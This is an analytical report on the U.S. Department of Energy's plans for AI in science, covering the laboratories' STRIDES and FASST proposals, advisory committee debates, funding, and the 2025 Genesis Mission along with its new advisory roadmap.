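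Three members of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), Valerie Taylor, Silvia Crivelli and Mary Ann Leung, were among the report's key contributors, so the committee was not an entirely independent audience. Stevens had already used the same slides to brief congressional staff. When Cristina Thomas, formerly of the manufacturer 3M, asked how ASCAC could help, Stevens asked it to support the initiative. Taylor asked how the wider computing community could help, and he called on it to unite behind the effort. ASCAC's minutes record no vote on the report or on STRIDES.

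Members asked about the risks. Roscoe Giles was worried that scientific models would "hallucinate", or make things up. Stevens blamed this largely on oddities in training data and thought that carefully selected data and human feedback would reduce it. He did not expect models ever to be completely accurate, and said that researchers needed a way to recognise made-up answers. Mark Dean asked how to prevent AI from causing harm. Stevens replied that no single solution would do and that researchers would have to develop many techniques.

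Satoshi Matsuoka said that many fields do not collect data continuously or in enough detail for a foundation model, and that biologists often repeat experiments far too few times. Stevens agreed, adding that DOE had no coherent way of handling data across its own programmes. Much of DOE's data would need a lot of work before anyone could train a model on it, which qualifies the laboratories' argument that the data gave DOE a special advantage.

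Money and staff were the other obstacles. Stevens hoped Congress might provide funding that year or the next, but a new law had just capped federal spending. The exascale project was about to end. It involved about 800 people at the laboratories, and Stevens suggested moving some of them to AI. Keren Bergman warned that it would be hard to start an AI initiative while people were leaving.

The day before, Giles had told Asmeret Berhe, the director of the Office of Science, that an exascale report had set out the concerns and opportunities in 2010, but budgets did not change until 2017. He asked how the committee could turn its present concerns about AI, quantum computing and the workforce into action. Berhe acknowledged that things move slowly in Washington. A similar seven-year delay after ASCAC's 2020 vote would have lasted until 2027.

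At the June meeting, ASCAC voted on a different report, about whether the United States could keep its lead in supercomputing. That report recommended a strategy covering at least ten years that would build on the country's strengths in simulation, AI, computer design and networks. AI was therefore one of several priorities in the committee's formal advice that year, which did not include STRIDES.

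When the committee met again in September, the laboratories' report was not on the agenda. Edward Seidel was concerned that the rush to AI had left traditional simulation without support. Simulation matters for AI too, because a surrogate learns from simulations and inherits their errors. Hal Finkel, ASCR's acting head of research, said that much of the core research served both, but that lawmakers were interested in investing heavily in AI. Later, the chair, Daniel Reed, asked how the committee could influence events at such an uncertain time. Giles said that its past suggestions had not reached high enough levels to have an effect, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's minutes.

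### Building the models

The laboratories had already begun building their own models without a new programme. Much of this work grew out of CANDLE, an exascale software project for applying deep learning to cancer. Its team also worked on large language models with another exascale project, ExaLearn. Hey told ASCAC in September 2023 that, before ChatGPT appeared, researchers had used prototypes of DOE's exascale computers to run language models trained on scientific data. With one family of models, GenSLMs, researchers applied language-model methods to genomes to study how the virus that causes COVID-19 evolves. This work won a special Gordon Bell prize, a leading supercomputing award, in 2022.

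Another group was developing software to extract information from cancer records for MOSSAIC, a joint project with the National Cancer Institute. An ASCAC subcommittee led by Hey praised the group for exploring foundation models, and the full committee approved the subcommittee's review in September. This was a much smaller endorsement than Stevens had asked for, but sixteen cancer registries were already using the group's technology, and the reviewers had examined the project in person.

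In June 2023 an international consortium was forming to build the most ambitious of the planned models, which would have a trillion parameters. The September minutes call the group the "Transition Processing Council", apparently a mistake for the Trillion Parameter Consortium. The planned model was far larger than the prototypes in the laboratories' own timetable, which had at most billions of parameters. Seidel said a senator was worried about DOE using ChatGPT, and Hey replied that the aim was instead to train models on scientific data for scientific problems.

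Training a model of this size requires a supercomputer partly because of memory. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes. Aurora, Argonne's exascale machine, has 10,624 nodes, each with about 0.77 terabytes of memory on its graphics processors. The parameters alone would need three nodes, and training the model takes several times more memory than storing them. Software therefore has to divide the model among many processors and coordinate their work.

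The consortium planned to use Megatron, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed for that software. ASCAC had argued in 2020 that commercial tools would not meet scientific needs, but the largest model the laboratories were helping to plan depended on them. DOE's distinctive contribution was therefore its data, scientists and computers.

Even the laboratories' advantage in computers was less clear than they made it sound. The U.S. Department of Energy report predicted that Aurora and Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge, would together have nearly five times the capacity of the system OpenAI had used for GPT-4. But it also estimated that GPT-4's initial training had taken months of dedicated time on an exascale-class system. A long training run on DOE's shared machines would have to compete with other users for time. By September 2023, Frontier had more than 1,500 users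 and 240 active projects.

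## The FASST proposal, Congress and the Genesis Mission

Rick Stevens returned to ASCAC on 29 May 2024, almost a year after presenting STRIDES, to discuss Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a proposed DOE-wide programme. The agenda listed his talk as a 45-minute "update" at the end of the day. The only scheduled vote was on a separate report about computing facilities.

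### What FASST would build

Stevens's *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* divided the programme into data, computing, models and applications. Staff would first prepare hundreds of petabytes of scientific data for training. New computers, separate from DOE's general-purpose supercomputers, would train about a dozen large models a year. Researchers would then adapt the models to hundreds or thousands of uses, such as running an experiment or checking a reactor's design.

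One family of foundation models would serve open science and another would serve national security. Stevens's slides gave no reason for the split, but a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so classified material has to stay out of any model that outside researchers use.

He also matched eleven models to DOE's missions. Ten would each cover one area: clean energy, the electricity grid, carbon management, environmental science, materials and chemistry, biology, particle physics, manufacturing, computing, and nuclear security. The eleventh, for "knowledge integration", would draw hypotheses from papers and code and coordinate the other ten. None of the descriptions mentions fusion, although fusion was to supply a tenth of the training data.

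The data target was 1,000 trillion tokens in about five years. Developers divide training data into small units called tokens, and in text a token is a short word or part of one. By Stevens's figures, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 had each trained on about 15 trillion. The comparison overstates the difference in information, because a long recording from an instrument can contain many tokens but little that is new. Stevens warned that slow data preparation would delay everything else, a serious risk given the state of DOE's data.

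A rule of thumb on Stevens's slides shows why the programme needed so much computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴, or 6 × 10²⁶, operations. Stevens wanted 200 exaflops (2 × 10²⁰ operations a second) for training within a few years, counted in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. At that speed, the run would take about 35 days and ten such runs nearly a year, which fits his plan to train about ten models annually. However, real training runs reach only part of a machine's peak speed, so some models would have had to be smaller or use less data.

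| Target for fiscal year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hubs | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Foundation models trained or updated | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Applications | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| AI computing (exaflops) | 20 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Active users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

FASST would also have needed about 2,000 full-time staff, more than twice the number of laboratory staff on the exascale project.

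### The case for a public programme

Stevens argued that American companies led the world in commercial AI, but that the government was investing too little in advanced AI for non-commercial, non-military purposes. He said companies alone would not meet DOE's needs in science and national security. He compared AI for Science to nuclear and particle physics, where projects had come to need more staff and equipment than a single research group could provide. To illustrate this, he showed a slide listing Llama 3's 327 authors.

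Officials who regulate AI need expertise from outside the companies they regulate, and Stevens also proposed DOE as a "trusted neutral party" to supply it. DOE has the technical staff, and evaluating nuclear risks requires classified knowledge that companies lack. But under FASST it would also have built advanced models, often with the same companies, so its neutrality would have been open to question. Congress broke up DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in the 1970s largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. DOE would only have advised regulators, but its conflict of interest would have been similar.

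Stevens also complained that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks when it should have been investing to gain an advantage. Hoisie (2025) made much the same point as a recommendation in *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory presentation. The contrast between reducing risk and investing is overdrawn, because a laboratory has to find out how a model fails before relying on it, and that is also much of the work of making the model safe. Stevens argued that DOE should lead partly because powerful AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He wanted FASST's models to follow human values and, where necessary, the laws of physics. His slides on particular dangers, including new biological agents and nuclear proliferation, were backup material for discussion.

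Stevens cited the 2020 ASCAC report in support of the proposal, describing it as "recommending major DOE AI4S program" (AI4S is short for AI for Science). He used this description on a slide about the laboratories' consultation of more than 1,300 researchers, and again that September in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* (Stevens, 2024), a talk to a supercomputing users' group. The description is accurate, but ASCAC's ten-year initiative was for the Office of Science alone, and the committee had not considered FASST's eleven models or its national security work. The report was also not independent of the town halls, which were part of that consultation.

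### The executive order and Congress

FASST's policy backing began with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required DOE to work with companies, universities and other agencies on foundation models for science, energy and national security, and to report on how AI could improve the electricity grid. It also made DOE, through the NNSA, the lead agency for reducing the risk that AI would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DOE had to build tools to test whether models could produce such threats and develop guardrails against them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

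DOE set up an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies in December 2023 in response to the order. Its director, Helena Fu, told ASCAC in September 2024 that the office was helping to plan FASST and testing models for nuclear and radiological risks. The office had no budget of its own, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2024).

On 16 July 2024 DOE announced a roadmap for FASST. As insideHPC reported in *DOE Announces AI for Science Roadmap* (2024), the department and its laboratories aimed to build the world's most powerful integrated AI systems for science, energy and national security. In September DOE asked the public for information to help it plan the programme, with responses due by 11 November. In slides prepared that month for another of its advisory committees, the Department of Energy (2024) still called FASST "a proposed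 initiative".

Congress would have had to pass both an authorisation law, which sets up a programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it, and a separate appropriation, which provides the money. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced an authorisation bill, the Department of Energy AI Act. Stevens summarised it as $12 billion over five years, an average of $2.4 billion a year, which is about five times the annual cost implied by ASCAC's exascale comparison in 2020. The bill had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

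The appropriations proposals were far smaller. For fiscal 2025 the Senate proposed $100 million for FASST and at least $160 million for other AI work in the Office of Science. The president had requested almost the same total, $259 million, for AI in that office before the Senate gave FASST its own budget line, so much of the $100 million may have been money already in the request under a new label. The House praised DOE's AI strategy in its proposal, but ASCAC's minutes record no FASST funding there.

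### Cost, companies and competing priorities

ASCAC discussed DOE's AI plans again on 26 September 2024. Martin Berzins, by then its chair, asked Fu how her office would manage relations with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. According to ASCAC, she replied that companies' models were getting better at scientific reasoning but would always need new scientific data, which DOE was well placed to supply. Companies could train on that data too, however, so her answer did not show why DOE should train a dozen large models a year.

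Stevens's own slides showed that FASST overlapped with work in industry. They included Microsoft models for designing materials and predicting molecular structures, and results suggesting that the largest Llama 3 model was close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. He advised DOE to start building applications with existing open models and replace them when better ones became available. That was sensible, but it meant that FASST's models would have to be enough of an improvement to justify their cost. They were most likely to do that in classified work and with data that companies had little reason to collect.

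When a member of the public asked about working with companies, Hal Finkel of ASCR said many AI developers recognised that they lacked expertise in particular sciences. He mentioned a partnership between Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on new materials. More than 500 preliminary proposals from researchers answered ASCR's 2024 call for AI projects, and ASCR chose 11, worth $67 million over three years. Valerie Taylor asked whether it would do more to meet this demand in the coming year. Finkel said AI was still a critical area but the budget was uncertain.

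AI and simulation also had competing hardware needs. Si Hammond of the NNSA told the committee that makers of graphics processors preferred to design for the low-precision numbers that AI uses, while many weapons simulations need high precision. Computers bought for FASST might therefore not have suited DOE's simulation users.

Another member of the public asked how the request for information related to FASST's funding. Fu said only that responses to the request would inform DOE's planning and might suggest partners. The charge DOE had issued to ASCAC that July asked it to review a graduate fellowship, not to assess FASST.

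### The end of ASCAC

The last ASCAC meeting listed in the Department of Energy's *Past Meetings* took place in January 2025. In February, President Trump told agencies to review their advisory committees and eliminate unnecessary ones that the law did not require. DOE terminated ASCAC and the Office of Science's five other advisory committees in early August, as McKenzie reported in *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees* (2025). The oldest committee, for high-energy physics, dated from 1967.

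DOE announced a single replacement, the Office of Science Advisory Committee (SCAC), on 30 September. Darío Gil, the new under secretary for science, said it would address cross-disciplinary research in a "streamlined and flexible way". The new committee took over the old committees' unfinished charges. Gil appointed its 21 members, and DOE named the physicist Persis Drell, a former director of the SLAC accelerator laboratory, as chair.

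A single committee can compare AI with a new particle accelerator, for example, which ASCAC could not do. But SCAC's 21 members cover everything from nuclear physics to biology, whereas ASCAC's 2023 charter provided for about 30 members on computing alone. SCAC therefore depends heavily on subcommittees and the outside experts who join them. In a letter to Drell, Gil (2026) asked for three subcommittees, on research facilities, quantum information science and the Genesis Mission.

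### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. According to the Data Foundation's *The Genesis Mission Forum* (2026), the order established the American Science and Security Platform and directed DOE and the White House science office to bring together federal scientific data and deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Gil became the mission's director as well as under secretary.

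The platform would combine datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. Researchers would access it through the American Science Cloud, a planned online environment connecting DOE's computing and experimental facilities. In his charge to SCAC, Gil (2026) said the platform would also be used to train scientific foundation models and automate research.

By mid-2026, DOE had awarded $320 million for the platform and offered another $294 million to teams working on scientific challenges. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, traces most of the money to DOE's regular budget, including funds for work that the Office of Science already supported. Together, the two sums are about a quarter of what the Manchin–Murkowski bill would have authorised for an average year.

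In July 2026, the White House announced a much larger sum of more than $5 billion in federal "commitments" from 20 agencies. According to UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a bulletin for universities and companies, these included datasets, facilities and future funding opportunities as well as research awards. The figure is therefore not comparable with an appropriation.

The same day, DOE announced its first projects, nearly 300 of them, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). Eighteen more awards in October completed a first-year group of 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). As of December 2026, most of the teams had been chosen less than five months earlier, too recently for their research to have shown much.

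Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported in November that Gil rejected claims that his office was diverting research money to Genesis. Genesis may be paying for projects that the Office of Science would have supported anyway, in which case little has changed except the name. Otherwise, it must be leaving less money for other research, because it is funded mainly from the regular budget.

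### How much of Genesis came from FASST

The office that helped to plan FASST continued after DOE's reorganisation in late 2025 as the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Genesis also took over existing Office of Science work, as IFP's account of its funding shows, although that work was not necessarily part of FASST.

The remaining evidence of a connection between FASST and the Genesis Mission is their similarity. Both programmes combine federal data, supercomputers, foundation models and automated experiments. In 2024 DOE wanted the world's most powerful integrated AI systems for science, and DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. This makes a connection plausible, but it does not prove that the order drew on FASST. The laboratories had been proposing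 most of these elements since 2019, so they could have come from many sources.

Genesis also differs from FASST. It involves many agencies, whereas FASST was a DOE programme. Stevens wanted one model for carbon management and another for environmental science, including climate, but SCAC's Genesis subcommittee has chosen biology, fusion and magnets as its main examples.

### What the new advisers have proposed

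In his charge of March 2026, Gil asked for a ten-year roadmap by July. He asked what the platform should include and how often DOE should renew it, how to choose the scientific challenges, and how to train a workforce. The charge did not cover whether the programme was a good use of the money, and neither did ASCAC's charge in 2020. Gil directed the programme and had appointed the committee's members.

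Suresh Garimella of the University of Arizona chairs the subcommittee, and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind is vice chair. The subcommittee's contributors include Mark Papermaster of the chip maker AMD and Derek Sutherland of the fusion company Realta. ASCAC's 2020 subcommittee had no members from industry. The new subcommittee has more direct knowledge of commercial AI, but some members' employers could gain from its recommendations.

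Its slides, *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (Garimella, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), propose linking DOE's facilities, building larger computers and using digital twins to replace much of the usual cycle of designing, building and testing. They also argue that public investment alone will not be enough.

The biology campaign would measure living cells, model them well enough to predict the effect of a change, and manufacture the result. New measurements would then improve the model. The main precedent is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which was trained on a public archive that DOE helps to support. AlphaFold2 is good evidence for the value of public data, but it also shows that a company can build the model. As the subcommittee acknowledges, AlphaFold2 predicts static structures, while the campaign needs to predict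 how molecules move and how whole cells behave.

The goal for fusion is a first American pilot plant by 2035. The subcommittee proposes combining data from more than 100 facilities, training a fusion foundation model and using AI to prevent disruptions. It expects AI to speed up fusion development by 10 to 100 times. That may be possible for simulations, but a plant also needs materials that withstand radiation and a way to produce its own tritium fuel. The plan includes both, and they need physical tests that faster software cannot replace.

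The magnet proposal is more specific. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare earth elements, and the United States relies on China at every stage of their production. Over five years, researchers would use surrogate models and partly automated experiments to search for alloys that need less of the scarcest elements or tolerate impurities in domestic ore. Garimella and colleagues set targets of ten times fewer experiments, 75% autonomy in routine experimental work and "model confidence exceeding 80%". The target for fewer experiments is a useful test if DOE also records how many the old methods need. The confidence target is a poor test because a model's confidence can be high even when its predictions are wrong.

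Under the charge, the roadmap had to go to the full committee for deliberation. The Department of Energy (2026) agenda for SCAC's 17 July meeting lists the roadmap among the day's "updates", with no vote scheduled.
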